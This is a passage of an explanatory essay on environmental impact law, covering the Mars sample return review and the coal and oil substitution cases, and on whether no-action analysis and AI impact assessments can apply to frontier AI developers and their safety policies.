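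Scientists want the samples partly because they might contain signs of life, which is also why they are a hazard. NASA classed the mission as a "restricted Earth return" because life may exist, or may once have existed, on Mars. NASA's rules normally require an impact statement for handling samples from such a mission, and still did in September 2026.

According to *NEPA*, NASA's web page on the review, the agency split the work in two. The first part covered the flights and the landing in detail, but covered the later transport of the samples and the laboratory that would contain them only in general terms. A second study would look closely at the transport and the laboratory, but only after NASA had used the first part to decide whether to fetch the samples.

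For the first part, NASA evaluated two alternatives, going ahead and no action. It summarized no action in a single sentence in its notice of the final statement, *National Environmental Policy Act; Mars Sample Return Campaign* (2023). NASA wrote that the campaign would not take place and that research on Mars would be "severely constrained" because sending good enough instruments there would be so costly and complex.

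A fair statement has to include that drawback. But the summary leaves out the main advantage of not going ahead, which is that it removes any risk of a Martian organism escaping from the capsule. It also skips the options in between. The space journalist Leonard David, in *Wait a Minute!*, reports that the draft drew nearly 75 public comments. Many urged NASA to test the samples on Mars first, and others suggested a laboratory in space, perhaps on the International Space Station. One supporter of NASA's plan replied that the purpose was to get the samples into the best laboratories, which are on Earth. If that is the purpose, no laboratory in space could meet it.

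NASA first addressed the unlikely disaster through engineering. In a later presentation, NASA (2024) described a design with three layers of protection: a primary container, ultraviolet sterilization of the container's outside, and a second vessel around it. Any one of the three could fail without a release.

NASA concluded in the draft that the potential effects would not be significant, because an accidental re-entry was fairly improbable and the samples were in any case "unlikely to pose a risk of significant ecological impact". A critical Science 2.0 blog post, *So many serious mistakes in NASA's Environmental Impact Statement*, quotes the key sentence.

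The wording about ecological impact matches a 1997 report from the National Research Council, which advises the government on science. In that report's chapter *The Potential for Large-Scale Effects*, the next sentence is "The risk is not zero, however." The council advised NASA to err on the side of caution, and the three layers of protection are consistent with that advice.

The draft combined two low probabilities without estimating how bad the outcome would be. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the capsule has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking and the samples have a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing something that could start a deadly pandemic. The chance of both is one in a billion. If the pandemic would kill a billion people, the expected loss is one life, which many people would accept for a great scientific discovery. But nobody has measured the second probability. If it is really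 a thousand times higher, the expected loss is a thousand lives, and "not significant" no longer seems right. Readers need to know the severity and the uncertainty to judge the risk, and the phrase "relatively low probability" gives neither.

A dispute about the baseline added to the problem. Rocks that asteroid impacts have knocked off Mars land on Earth naturally, and NASA cited this as a reason not to worry. A critic who had commented on the draft replied beneath David's article, quoting a 2009 National Research Council study that had rejected the meteorite argument because an organism that could survive in a sealed tube might not survive being blasted into space. The argument worked better for the collider, because cosmic rays naturally produce the same kind of collision.

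The EPA found no significant environmental concerns in the draft, but noted that NASA was still studying how the capsule might break up and how material might spread beyond the landing site. Aerospace America reports that one campaign group feared a repeat of 2004, when NASA's Genesis probe, returning with particles from the Sun, crashed in the same Utah desert and broke open after its parachutes failed to deploy.

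NASA's final statement identified no significant adverse impacts. The agency signed its decision on 3 November 2023 and announced in a notice that it would carry out the flights.

NASA has not brought the sample tubes back from Mars. An independent board reported on the Mars Sample Return program in September 2023, and NASA responded the following April and began looking for cheaper designs (NASA, 2024). In January 2025, according to Payload's *NASA Punts Mars Sample Return Decision*, the head of NASA left the choice between two options to the next administration. The cost had reached $11 billion. In January 2026 Congress declined to fund the existing program, though it kept some money for related technology.

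So the government ended up close to the no-action alternative because of the budget, and there is no sign that the impact statement played a part. Scientists have kept working on the biological risk. *Mars sample return campaign* (2026), published in May, presents a protocol for testing samples for biohazards. The team's tasks included defining what a biological hazard is. That work would have been useful to readers in 2023, when NASA asked them to accept that the hazard was not significant.

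Martian samples may reach Earth anyway, because China plans to launch its own mission to collect some in about 2028. A fuller no-action analysis would have covered who else might bring samples back and whether their containers would be as good.

### Does NEPA reach frontier AI?

The requirement to prepare an environmental impact statement mostly doesn't apply to AI development. A company that trains a model with its own money, on its own computers, doesn't have to prepare one, however dangerous the model might be.

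One obstacle is that the Act covers only major federal actions. Since 2023 it has defined these as actions "subject to substantial Federal control and responsibility", and it excludes projects with little or no federal money or involvement. The collider case shows that even half a billion dollars of federal money may not be enough if the government has no say in how others use what it paid for. For data centers, President Trump ordered agencies in July 2025 to presume that federal financial support covering less than half of a project's cost does not make it a major federal action.

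A law that only required AI developers to report to the government probably wouldn't change this. In *Flint Ridge Development Co. v. Scenic Rivers Association of Oklahoma* (1976), a federal rule required land developers to file a disclosure statement, which took effect automatically after 30 days. *Major Cases Interpreting the National Environmental Policy Act* explains that the Supreme Court held no impact statement was necessary, because the housing department had no power to delay the filing while it wrote one. NEPA would have a federal decision to apply to if companies needed a license to train a frontier model and officials were free to refuse it, but no such license exists.

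A second obstacle is that NEPA covers effects on the physical environment. The leading case followed the partial meltdown in 1979 of one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The owner wanted to restart the other reactor. Residents argued that regulators had to study the harm that living beside a working reactor again would do to their mental health and their community. In *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983), the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that NEPA requires a "reasonably close causal relationship" between a change in the physical environment and the harm, and that the residents' distress came from the risk of an accident, which is not itself a physical change.

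The regulators still had to consider what an actual accident would do, so the ruling covers catastrophes but excludes many of the harms people fear from AI. Lost jobs, political manipulation and emptied bank accounts can be very serious without altering air, land or water. In a 1995 case described in the same guide, the Ninth Circuit held that NEPA does not apply to federal actions that leave the natural physical environment unaltered. A model that helped someone make and release a pathogen would have physical effects, but a court might find that the criminal's choices made the connection too remote. The microbe laboratory in California is an encouraging precedent for people who want such risks studied, because the Energy Department assessed theft by terrorists, although the pathogens in that case would have been in the government's own building.

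Data centers, by contrast, use land, water and a great deal of electricity, and some need federal permission. If a company wanted to fill part of a marsh to build one, it would need a wetlands permit from the Army Corps of Engineers, and the permit would be a federal action. The Corps would study the marsh and perhaps the water supply. Its no-action alternative would describe the marsh without the building.

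The Corps would almost certainly not study the models the company planned to train inside. In *Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen* (2004), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an agency is not the legal cause of an effect it has no authority to prevent. The agency in that case wrote safety rules for Mexican trucks, which the President had decided to let into the country. It had no power to keep the trucks out, so it did not have to study their pollution. Similarly, the Corps can protect wetlands but has no authority over what anyone trains on a computer. *Seven County*, which lets agencies leave out the effects of separate projects, supports the same conclusion.

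Studying models at the permit stage would also be difficult in practice. A data center may run for decades and train many models, and the company applies for its permit before it has designed most of them. If the Corps refused the permit, the company could rent computers elsewhere and train the same model there.

The case for applying NEPA to a model would be strongest if the government developed the model itself, for instance at the Energy Department's national laboratories. Wright's reasoning about the breeder fits such a program fairly well, because the agency would be spending public money on a technology it expected others to use widely. Challengers would still need to identify a formal proposal, as *Kleppe* requires, and show physical effects that the agency could foresee. Electricity and water use would be easy to document, but the agency might reasonably answer that the Act does not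 cover anything else about the model.

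## If one developer holds back, will others build the same thing?

When an agency refuses a project, other people respond, so in 1981 the Council on Environmental Quality told agencies to include "predictable actions by others" in the no-action alternative. For example, if an agency refuses a railway, the trucks used instead may do more harm than the trains would have.

That example has a single facility and one obvious alternative to the railway. Coal and oil companies argue more broadly that the world will burn the same amount of fuel whoever produces it. If they are right, refusing a mine only moves the damage elsewhere. AI developers make much the same argument about their models. Courts have more experience with the argument in coal and oil cases, where they can check it against decades of price and output figures.

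### Coal from another mine

After completing an impact statement in 2010, the Bureau of Land Management approved leases on four tracts of coal beside two mines in Wyoming's Powder River Basin. The mines produced 230 million tons a year, about a fifth of all US coal. Without the leases, they would have closed once their existing reserves ran out. Burning that much coal releases about 382 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, roughly 6% of US emissions in 2008. Yet the bureau concluded that refusing the leases would probably not reduce national emissions, because other mines would supply the same amount of coal.

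In *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management* (2017), the Tenth Circuit called this the "perfect substitution" assumption and rejected it for two reasons. First, the bureau had no evidence for it. The bureau had not looked at how much coal the country had elsewhere, how quickly mines could extract it, or how much more it would cost than Powder River coal. Second, the assumption contradicted basic economics. The bureau itself expected the replacement coal to cost more, and power companies use less coal when its price rises. According to a federal energy forecast that the bureau had relied on for other points, the country would burn 16% less coal if it cost 52% more than expected in 2030.

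The court expected the bureau to support its own claim, even though the environmental groups had offered no figures when they objected to the draft. It wanted enough data for a reader to see why leasing and not leasing would lead to the same emissions. It did not insist on a computer model, although a suitable one existed.

Wyoming defended the assumption by arguing that the replacement coal would come from the same basin and cost no more. The Tenth Circuit replied that the bureau had never said so. The argument was also weak because the bureau controls much of the coal in the basin. For Wyoming to be right, the bureau would probably have had to refuse these leases and then approve others nearby. A decision-maker that controls the likely replacements can't treat them as other people's decisions.

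The bureau lost the case, but the court left the leases in place and ordered only a revised study. Companies were already mining three of the four tracts.

### Oil from countries with weaker rules

The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management went further and claimed that not drilling would be worse for the climate than drilling. Hilcorp Alaska wanted to build a gravel island in the Beaufort Sea and extract about 120 million barrels of oil over 15 to 20 years. The bureau estimated that the project would cause 64.57 million metric tons of greenhouse gas emissions, measured as carbon dioxide, and that the no-action alternative would cause 89.94 million.

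The bureau said that if Hilcorp did not drill, replacement oil would come from places with weaker environmental standards, and ships would carry it farther. That could be true of each barrel. But the bureau also assumed in its model that people outside the United States would use the same amount of oil whether or not Hilcorp drilled. More Alaskan oil would lower the world price a little, and people abroad would then buy more. The bureau left out the emissions from that extra oil.

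The bureau defended the omission by saying that the effect would be very small and that it lacked reliable information about foreign consumption. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. Bernhardt* (2020), the Ninth Circuit found that the bureau had cited no evidence for either point. Researchers at the Stockholm Environment Institute had already made a similar estimate for the Keystone oil pipeline, using a simple calculation based on published figures. The court held that the bureau must either estimate the foreign emissions or explain thoroughly why it could not and summarize the existing research. The court canceled the project's approval, partly for this reason and partly because of flaws in a study of polar bears.

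The Ninth Circuit rejected the environmental groups' related objection that the bureau had used a market model for the no-action alternative but simply added up emissions for the project. An assessor can add the replacement oil's emissions to the no-action total or subtract them from the project's total, and the difference between the totals is the same either way. Counting them in both totals or in neither would be a mistake.

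Both rulings came before *Seven County* required judges to defer to agencies on the scope of their studies, so an agency could now more easily decline to estimate foreign oil consumption. The Arctic ruling also relied on a now-repealed regulation about missing information, and on the judges' refusal to defer to the bureau on economics. The coal ruling is probably more secure, because it only required the agency to give reasons for a claim it had chosen to make, not to broaden its study.

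### Partial substitution in the British cases

Substitution was a side issue in the UK Supreme Court's *R (Finch) v Surrey County Council* (2024). Sarah Finch challenged her county council's approval of a project to extract oil from six wells over 20 years at Horse Hill, in Surrey. The developer's study covered emissions at the site but not emissions from burning the oil. According to the court's *Press Summary of R (Finch) v Surrey County Council* (2024), three of the five justices held that the study had to cover both, because everyone agreed that someone would inevitably burn the oil.

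The developer had argued that it could not control those emissions. Lord Leggatt, writing for the majority, thought it had full control over them: "If no oil is extracted, no combustion emissions will occur." Landmark Chambers' *Supreme Court requires assessment of downstream environmental effects* reproduces the passage.

If the wells at Horse Hill stayed shut, other producers might pump more oil. Lord Leggatt addressed this near the start of his judgment, citing a United Nations report which found that each barrel left undeveloped reduces worldwide consumption by 0.2 to 0.6 barrels. By that estimate, other producers replace 40% to 80% of what one producer leaves in the ground. Mayer and Slowik (2025), in *A duty to assess an oil project's downstream greenhouse gas emissions*, put the replaced share at 20% to 60%, apparently because they took the drop in consumption to be the share replaced.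 On either reading, refusing a well still reduces emissions, though by less than the well would have produced.

The majority did not require the council to calculate this net effect. It accepted the total emissions from burning all the oil, about 10.6 million metric tons of carbon dioxide. Mayer and Slowik argue that this makes the task look easier than it is, because the uncertain part is how much of the oil other producers would replace. They also list kinds of substitution that the court did not consider. New oil might displace coal, which is dirtier, or gas, which is cleaner. A well-regulated British well might displace a foreign one with laxer standards.

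The next case tested a claim of perfect substitution. West Cumbria Mining wanted to open a coal mine at Whitehaven, in north-west England. The company argued that every tonne from Whitehaven would mean exactly one tonne less from somewhere else, as Richard Buxton's *Successful Challenge to Cumbria Coal Mine* explains. According to Burges Salmon's *Climate change litigation*, the minister who approved the mine found, though not consistently, that substitution would be only partial, and then concluded that he did not need to decide whether it would be perfect.

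In *Friends of the Earth Limited v Secretary of State for Levelling Up* (2024), the High Court canceled the permission. Three months earlier, the Supreme Court had overturned Mr Justice Holgate's ruling against Finch. He now held that the minister could not leave the question open. The minister's finding that Whitehaven would be a "net zero" mine also failed, because it depended on the same assumption.

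Courts elsewhere have mostly reached a similar view, according to Mayer and Slowik. A court in Queensland, Australia, once held that stopping a coal mine would have no effect on world demand, because buyers would find the coal elsewhere, but it has since moved away from that argument. A Scottish court seems to have accepted the same argument for a North Sea oil field.

### How an AI model differs from a barrel of oil

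The economics behind these rulings does not carry over neatly to AI, where replacement could be more complete than it is for oil. Every barrel of oil has to come out of the ground, so a missing barrel makes oil slightly scarcer and more expensive. A developer, however, can serve a model to one more customer without training another model. If one company holds back, a single rival with enough chips might serve all the customers that company would have had. The rival could also spend the revenue from those customers on its next model.

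In other ways, substitution by rivals could be less complete for AI than for oil. An AI developer learns a lot from a rival's new model, starting with the fact that such a model is possible, while a drilling company learns little about its own oil field when a competitor opens a well. An AI developer that holds back may therefore keep its rivals from learning something that would help them build the same thing.

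"Others will build it anyway" can also mean either replacement or redundancy. In replacement, a rival builds a model, or sells more of one, because the first developer held back. In redundancy, rivals will have comparable models whatever the first developer does, so those models belong in the baseline. Their presence may mean that one more model adds little danger. If a criminal can already get good advice on making a pathogen from four models, a fifth might not help much. It would still add some risk if its safeguards were easier to defeat, or if the danger came from the model's own behavior rather than from the people using it.

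### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Several developers have written a version of this argument into their safety policies. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a model with similarly dangerous capabilities and weaker safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

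The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic's model would then add little to the risk. If it did so, Anthropic promised to acknowledge how high the overall risk had become and to press the US government to regulate. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

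In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's framework from the same month judged a model's danger by how far it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a model that gave attackers only what they could get elsewhere would not meet the threshold.

The OpenAI and early Anthropic clauses mostly rely on redundancy, because they apply when a rival already has a dangerous model or soon will. Anthropic's later argument concerns replacement and who does the replacing, and it resembles the Arctic oil bureau's claim that the substitute would come from somewhere with weaker standards.

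OpenAI's conditions go some way towards what the courts asked of agencies. A company that has to confirm the facts and publish the change can't just assert that its restraint would be pointless. The conditions also require OpenAI to keep its safeguards ahead of the rival's. If two companies both followed that rule, neither could use the other's safeguards as a reason to go lower. Without it, each could cite the other's last cut to justify its next one. Anthropic's 2024 clause had no such requirement.

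Under these clauses, though, the company decides whether a rival's model is comparable, and unlike a judge reading the evidence, it has a commercial interest in the answer. The clauses also cover only what a rival's release means for the company's own safeguards, not how the company's release would affect its rivals' plans.

### How soon a replacement arrives

The earliest well-known case involved GPT-2, a system that wrote passable English but would now seem very weak. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but withheld the largest version because it feared that people would use it to produce spam and fake news. That August, two computer scientists from Brown University released their own copy, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released the original in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

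Holding back GPT-2 gave outside researchers about six months to study how well they could detect the model's output, so the episode does not prove that holding back is futile. The two scientists who replicated the model had OpenAI's published description to work from, so the episode also does not show how long they would have taken if OpenAI had never built it.

Later gaps have often been short too. OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, in January 2025 and let anyone download its weights. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated in late 2024 that the best downloadable models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the test. A year later it put the average at about three months.

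These lags are good evidence that others will soon build a similar model if a developer trains one but doesn't release it. They are weaker evidence for the case where the developer never trains it. Researchers measured the lags while the leaders kept releasing models, so followers could study the results, copy the methods and sometimes train on the leaders' outputs. If the leaders had stopped, the followers might have taken longer. Test scores also tend to overstate how far followers have caught up, because followers can aim at established tests.

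A developer that pauses alone gains little time if its closest rival is only slightly behind. Suppose the developer would reach a dangerous capability in 100 days and the rival in 103. If the developer pauses for six weeks, the rival gets there first, and the pause delays the capability by only three days. If the rival were two months behind, the same pause would delay it by the full six weeks.

The rival might also need more than 103 days if it no longer had the developer's results to learn from. Perfect substitution would mean no delay at all, so even a three-day delay contradicts it, and the Arctic oil bureau got into trouble for treating a small effect as none. The figure measures time, not risk, so it does not show whether the delay would make the world safer.

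### Putting the argument into numbers

A simple formula makes it easier to see what a developer has to believe. Let *p* be the risk that the developer's own model would add, *r* the risk from a replacement if one appears, and *s* the chance that holding back leads someone to supply one. Then:

Change in risk from abstaining = *s* × *r* − *p*

If others will not build the same thing, holding back makes the world safer. In the invented figures below, the developer's own model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe.

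| Chance of replacement (*s*) | Risk from the replacement (*r*) | Change in risk from abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1% | 0.1 points lower |
| 0.9 | 1.5% | 0.35 points higher |
| 0.5 | 1.5% | 0.25 points lower |

In the top row, a replacement is very likely and just as dangerous, so abstaining helps only a little. In the middle row, the replacement is 50% more dangerous than the original, and abstaining makes things worse. In the bottom row, the replacement is as dangerous as in the middle row but has only a 50% chance of appearing, so abstaining helps again.

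The answer changes sign when *r* equals *p* divided by *s*. At a 90% chance of replacement, that happens when the replacement is about 11% riskier than the original. Nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe from an AI model anywhere near that precisely. A developer that thinks it is slightly more careful than its rivals, as most probably do, can therefore conclude, without any evidence an outsider could check, that it should go ahead. At a 50% chance, the developer would have to make the much bolder claim that the replacement would be more than twice as risky.

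The coal and oil cases fit the same formula, with emissions in place of risk. The Bureau of Land Management in effect set *s* at 1 and *r* equal to *p*, so refusing the leases would not change emissions. The Arctic bureau's figures put *s* × *r* at 89.94 million tons and *p* at 64.57 million, so not drilling looked worse by about 25 million tons. The range in *Finch* implies that *s* is between 0.4 and 0.8, so leaving a barrel in the ground avoids 20% to 60% of its emissions if the replacement oil is equally dirty.

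An AI developer that relied on this argument could do what the courts asked of the agencies. It could name the rivals it expects to build the same thing, say how far behind they are and whether they have the chips, and explain why it thinks their safeguards are weaker. Some of that information is public, and others could at least dispute the rest. The developer could also give a range for *s* and *r* and show at which values the answer changes sign.

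### Delay, imitation and abstaining together

The formula gives the same result whether the replacement arrives next week or in two years, but a delay can reduce risk if people use it to prepare. Suppose the replacement in the middle row of the table arrives a year later, and in the meantime hospitals stockpile treatments and software companies fix weaknesses the model could exploit. If that work cuts the replacement's risk from 1.5% to 1.1%, abstaining goes from clearly harmful to roughly neutral. A three-day delay would not allow much of this work. A long delay would not help either if nobody prepared, or if the first developer would have used its own model to speed up the repairs.

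The formula also leaves out the risk from rivals imitating the developer's model. A successful release shows rivals which methods work and persuades their investors to pay for more chips. Suppose this adds 0.2 points to the risk of going ahead. In the middle row, the total risk would then be 1.2 points for going ahead and 1.35 for abstaining, so abstaining would still be worse, but by 0.15 points instead of 0.35. If imitation added 0.4 points, abstaining would be less risky.

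The formula's most serious flaw is the assumption that every other developer will carry on. The likely replacements for one leading developer's model come from the other leading developers, who may be making the same calculation.

Suppose that three developers each plan a model carrying 1 point of risk and, for simplicity, that the risks add up. If all three go ahead, the total is 3 points. If one abstains, there is a 90% chance that one of the others rushes out an extra model to win the abstaining developer's customers, and a rushed model carries 1.5 points. The expected total is then 2 points from the planned models plus 1.35 from the possible rushed one, or 3.35 points. The developer that abstained has lost business and increased the expected risk. The same would happen if either of the others abstained alone, so each can honestly cite safety as a reason to go ahead.

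Suppose all three abstain. Only weaker companies can then fill the gaps, and each gap has a 30% chance of being filled by a model that carries 1.5 points. The total is 3 × 0.3 × 1.5, or 1.35 points, less than half of what it was. The replacements are still riskier than the originals, but there are far fewer of them because the companies most able to supply them have also stopped. A developer that considers only what happens if it alone holds back would miss this reduction.

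The same reasoning applies to the six-week pause, which gained only three days because the closest rival kept working. If every leading developer stopped work on new models for six weeks, the delay could be close to six weeks.

Lord Sales, dissenting in *Finch*, thought that a county council was in no position to deal with emissions from burning oil, because the balance between energy and climate is a matter for national governments and for agreements between them. A council can refuse only the wells in its own county, so it will always have some reason to think that refusal is futile. A government that sets a policy for every well in the country removes many of the replacements at once, though foreign producers remain. The Bureau of Land Management could have taken a similarly broad approach in the Powder River Basin by considering how much coal to lease overall, instead of assuming for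 each tract that another mine would replace its coal.

AI developers cannot set policy for each other, but a developer can make its restraint conditional. It might commit to holding back a certain kind of model only if named rivals do the same. The developer loses little if the others refuse, and the offer removes the reason each of them gives for going ahead, which is that the others will. Compliance is hard to check, because a company can see that a rival has released a model but can't easily see whether the rival is training one. A developer that suspects cheating must again decide alone whether to hold back.

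## Which AI impact assessments already ask about not building the system?

Legal scholars were adapting the environmental impact statement to AI years before today's general-purpose models. They were mostly worried about government agencies using software to make decisions about people, such as whom to stop, whom to house and which teachers to keep. Some of their proposals, and some of the official assessments that followed, include a question about not using AI. Few explain how to answer it, and in most the answer has no consequences.

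### Three proposals based on environmental law

In *Disparate Impact in Big Data Policing*, Selbst (2017) proposed that police departments publish an "algorithmic impact statement" before adopting software that predicts where crimes will happen or who will commit them. Such software learns from police records, so it can repeat the discrimination in them. Selbst found that five of the six rules on alternatives in the 1978 NEPA regulations could carry over directly, including the no-action alternative. The exception was the rule on alternatives outside an agency's jurisdiction, because a police department usually makes this kind of decision alone.

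If the software's discriminatory effect was unavoidable and unacceptable, the department would have to "actively consider not going forward". It would also have to describe the drawbacks of doing without the software, such as weaker enforcement. Selbst thought this comparison was crucial because policing without the software also discriminates, and the department needed to find out whether the software would increase or reduce that discrimination.

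Selbst expected departments to neglect the no-action alternative because vendors market these systems as a way to save money, and the savings appear in the department's budget while the harm falls on residents. He therefore wanted the statement finished before the department spent anything. Otherwise the department would consider only how to go ahead, and the person who had committed the money would probably help write the statement. The duty to prepare one would be mostly procedural, and Selbst accepted that it would not necessarily stop a department determined to discriminate.

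The next year, the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, published a framework for all public agencies. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) proposes that an agency disclose a system, assess its likely effects and take public comments before acquiring it, then repeat the assessment regularly, perhaps every two years. One stated aim was to help communities determine "where – or if –" the use of a system is acceptable. But the framework does not require the agency to study alternatives or no action, only to explain why the system would have a net positive effect on the communities concerned. A system could pass that test by improving on the present process, even if hiring two more caseworkers would have improved it more.

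The framework is stricter about what happens after an assessment. People could challenge a poor assessment before an oversight body or a court, and Reisman and colleagues wanted a successful challenge to be able to block the use of a system that did not benefit the communities it affected. They cite a law in Santa Clara County, California, that requires elected supervisors to approve new surveillance technology before anyone uses it.

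Reisman and colleagues also describe a case in New Orleans, where the data company Palantir gave the police its analysis software for free, which made the arrangement less visible to the city council. After reporters revealed it in 2018, the mayor's office let the contract expire. Reisman and colleagues suggest that the city might have rejected the software if it had assessed it first. That is plausible, although publicity was enough to end the arrangement without an assessment.

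Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a "human impact statement" that companies would adopt voluntarily, because she saw little prospect of government regulation. Its six criteria were based largely on Selbst's work. A company would look for less discriminatory alternatives, consider each in detail and explain which it preferred. But the alternatives were different designs for the algorithm, and the criteria did not include the option of taking no action. Katyal presented her list as a summary of Selbst's longer discussion, so she may not have omitted that option deliberately.

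The omission matters because, of the three proposals, Katyal's is the closest to a frontier developer's situation. A company could meet all six of her criteria by comparing several ways to build a system, without considering whether to build it. Katyal worried that a company's self-interest would influence what it wrote, which is partly why she also argued for protecting whistleblowers.

### The NIST framework

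The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes a widely used guide to managing AI risks, meant for organizations that build or use AI. In the first stages, an organization works out what a system is for, whom it might affect and how. According to NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the organization should then know enough to make an "initial go/no-go decision about whether to design, develop, or deploy" the system.

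The question comes up again once the organization has measured the risks. NIST's *Manage*, part of an online playbook that accompanies the framework, calls for a decision on "whether its development or deployment should proceed". It also tells organizations to take account of "viable non-AI alternative systems, approaches, or methods". For a frontier model, this wording would cover both not training it and not releasing it.

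NIST gives much less advice on how to decide. Its suggested actions for deciding whether to proceed involve tracking and weighing the system's own risks and benefits, but none describes how to forecast what would happen without the system. NIST also suggests setting up a process to consider non-AI alternatives, meaning methods that are not automated or only partly automated, but does not explain how to compare them with the AI system. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, had asked for more on these points when it commented on a draft in 2022.

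The framework is also voluntary, and NIST says organizations can use as many or as few of the playbook's suggestions as they like. A company could adopt all the suggestions about testing and ignore the question of whether to proceed. NIST is revising the framework, so the wording may change.

### Assessments that governments require or recommend

Canada requires an impact assessment from federal departments that want to automate decisions about people. The department fills in a questionnaire, which *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* describes as "checklist-style". The answers produce a score that puts the system at one of four impact levels, and higher levels bring stricter requirements, such as having a human make the final decision.

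In 2023 the Canadian government added questions about a department's reasons for automating. The department must state whether it considered non-automated processes, why it preferred automation, and what would happen if it did not deploy the system, which is the no-action alternative. In completed questionnaires, departments tend to answer this last question with losses, such as slower or poorer service. The question makes it easy to list the harms of not acting and leave out the benefits, as does the clause that Congress added to NEPA in the same year. No score prohibits a system, but a system scored at the highest level needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

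Article 27 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires public bodies and some private companies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use certain high-risk systems. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what could go wrong, how people will oversee it, and how they will respond to any harm. The article doesn't mention alternatives or not using the system. The requirement was due to take effect in August 2026, but in late 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

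Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, proposes the main parts of a template for these assessments. He describes the Act as mainly a product safety law built around acceptable risk. Lawmakers tolerated some side effects in return for the future benefits of innovation. A regulator working on that basis can keep a dangerous product off the market but has no particular reason to ask whether an acceptable product is better than no product.

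Other European rules are stricter. The AI Act bans a few uses outright, such as some kinds of social scoring, but lawmakers set those bans in advance, so they don't depend on an assessment. Under EU data protection law, an organization planning risky processing of personal data must assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate. If the organization can't reduce a high risk, it must consult the data protection authority, which can ban the processing based on the assessment. However, Reisman and colleagues point out that organizations don't have to make these assessments public.

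The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, adopted a non-binding assessment method called HUDERIA in 2024. Its first stage includes an initial judgment about whether AI is an appropriate solution to the problem. This is a good time to ask, since the organization considering AI may not have bought or built anything yet. The Council's AI treaty, opened for signature the same year, requires governments that join to assess whether they need a moratorium or ban on uses they consider incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

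In the United States, a White House memorandum of March 2024 set rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. If an agency could not quantify the benefit of a system that affected people's safety or rights, it had to show that AI suited the task better than other strategies. It was not supposed to use the AI unless the benefits meaningfully outweighed the risks. Of these instruments, the memorandum came closest to requiring decision-makers to act on the result of a comparison.

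The Trump administration replaced the memorandum in April 2025 with one intended mainly to speed up adoption. Agencies must still assess "high-impact" AI before deploying it, which includes documenting its purpose, expected benefit and possible effects. They must also stop using a high-impact system that does not meet the minimum safeguards, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

| Proposal or instrument | Non-AI alternative | Not proceeding | Power to require a stop |
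|---|---|---|---|
| Selbst | Only as part of no action | Yes, as a required alternative | No |
| Reisman and colleagues | Not required | Stated as an aim, with no required analysis | Yes, after a successful public challenge |
| Katyal | No, only other designs | No | No |
| NIST | Yes | Yes, for both development and deployment | No, because it is voluntary |
| Canada | Yes | Yes, by asking what would follow | Only by refusing approval at the highest level |
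| EU AI Act, Article 27 | No | No | No, though the Act bans some uses |
| HUDERIA | Asks whether AI is an appropriate solution | Yes, at the first stage | No, because it is not binding |
| US agencies, 2025 | Asks for the expected benefit of AI | Asks agencies to record that they accept the risk | Yes, if safeguards are missing and there is no waiver |

The two columns on the right show little relation between whether an instrument asks about not proceeding and whether it can make anyone stop. NIST asks the broadest question about not proceeding but can't make anyone stop. US agencies may have to stop using a system if it lacks safeguards, but they can fix that by adding them. The current versions of these instruments don't require any organization to abandon a system simply because doing without it would be better.

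### What happens when people fill them in

Little evidence shows how assessors answer these questions. Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert (2023), in *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems*, examined one completed Canadian questionnaire, for a tool that read and assessed employee reviews. It began with yes/no questions, such as whether the stakes of the decision were very high, and left no room to elaborate. They concluded that the process might work mainly as a "bureaucratic rubber stamp". They looked at only one case, and they wrote before Canada added its questions about reasons for automating. Even with those questions, a department could say it had considered a non-automated process after doing little work on one.

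Mehta and colleagues also looked at China, where companies must file short written answers about their algorithms, including a security self-assessment. Two researchers read part of a filing on the trending list of the social network Weibo and found it so general that an outsider could have guessed its contents. So written answers don't solve the problem either if nobody checks them.

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, designed a process in which outside experts interview everyone from managers to the people a system affects, score the system against a list of good practices, and recommend improvements. They tested it on a document-tagging tool at a large company and a tool for allocating housing help at a government agency, then interviewed six experts. They found early evidence that assessors could use the process in very different organizations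 and identify problems specific to each system.

The results are encouraging but limited, since the researchers applied their own method to only two systems. They tested whether assessors could find problems, but didn't test whether an organization would drop a system because of them. Kim and colleagues describe their approach as constructive and aimed at improvement, and an assessor hired to improve a system would find it awkward to recommend abandoning it. Kim and colleagues also cite research showing that many existing tools concentrate on technical work and neglect earlier stages, including the one where an organization decides what value a system would have.

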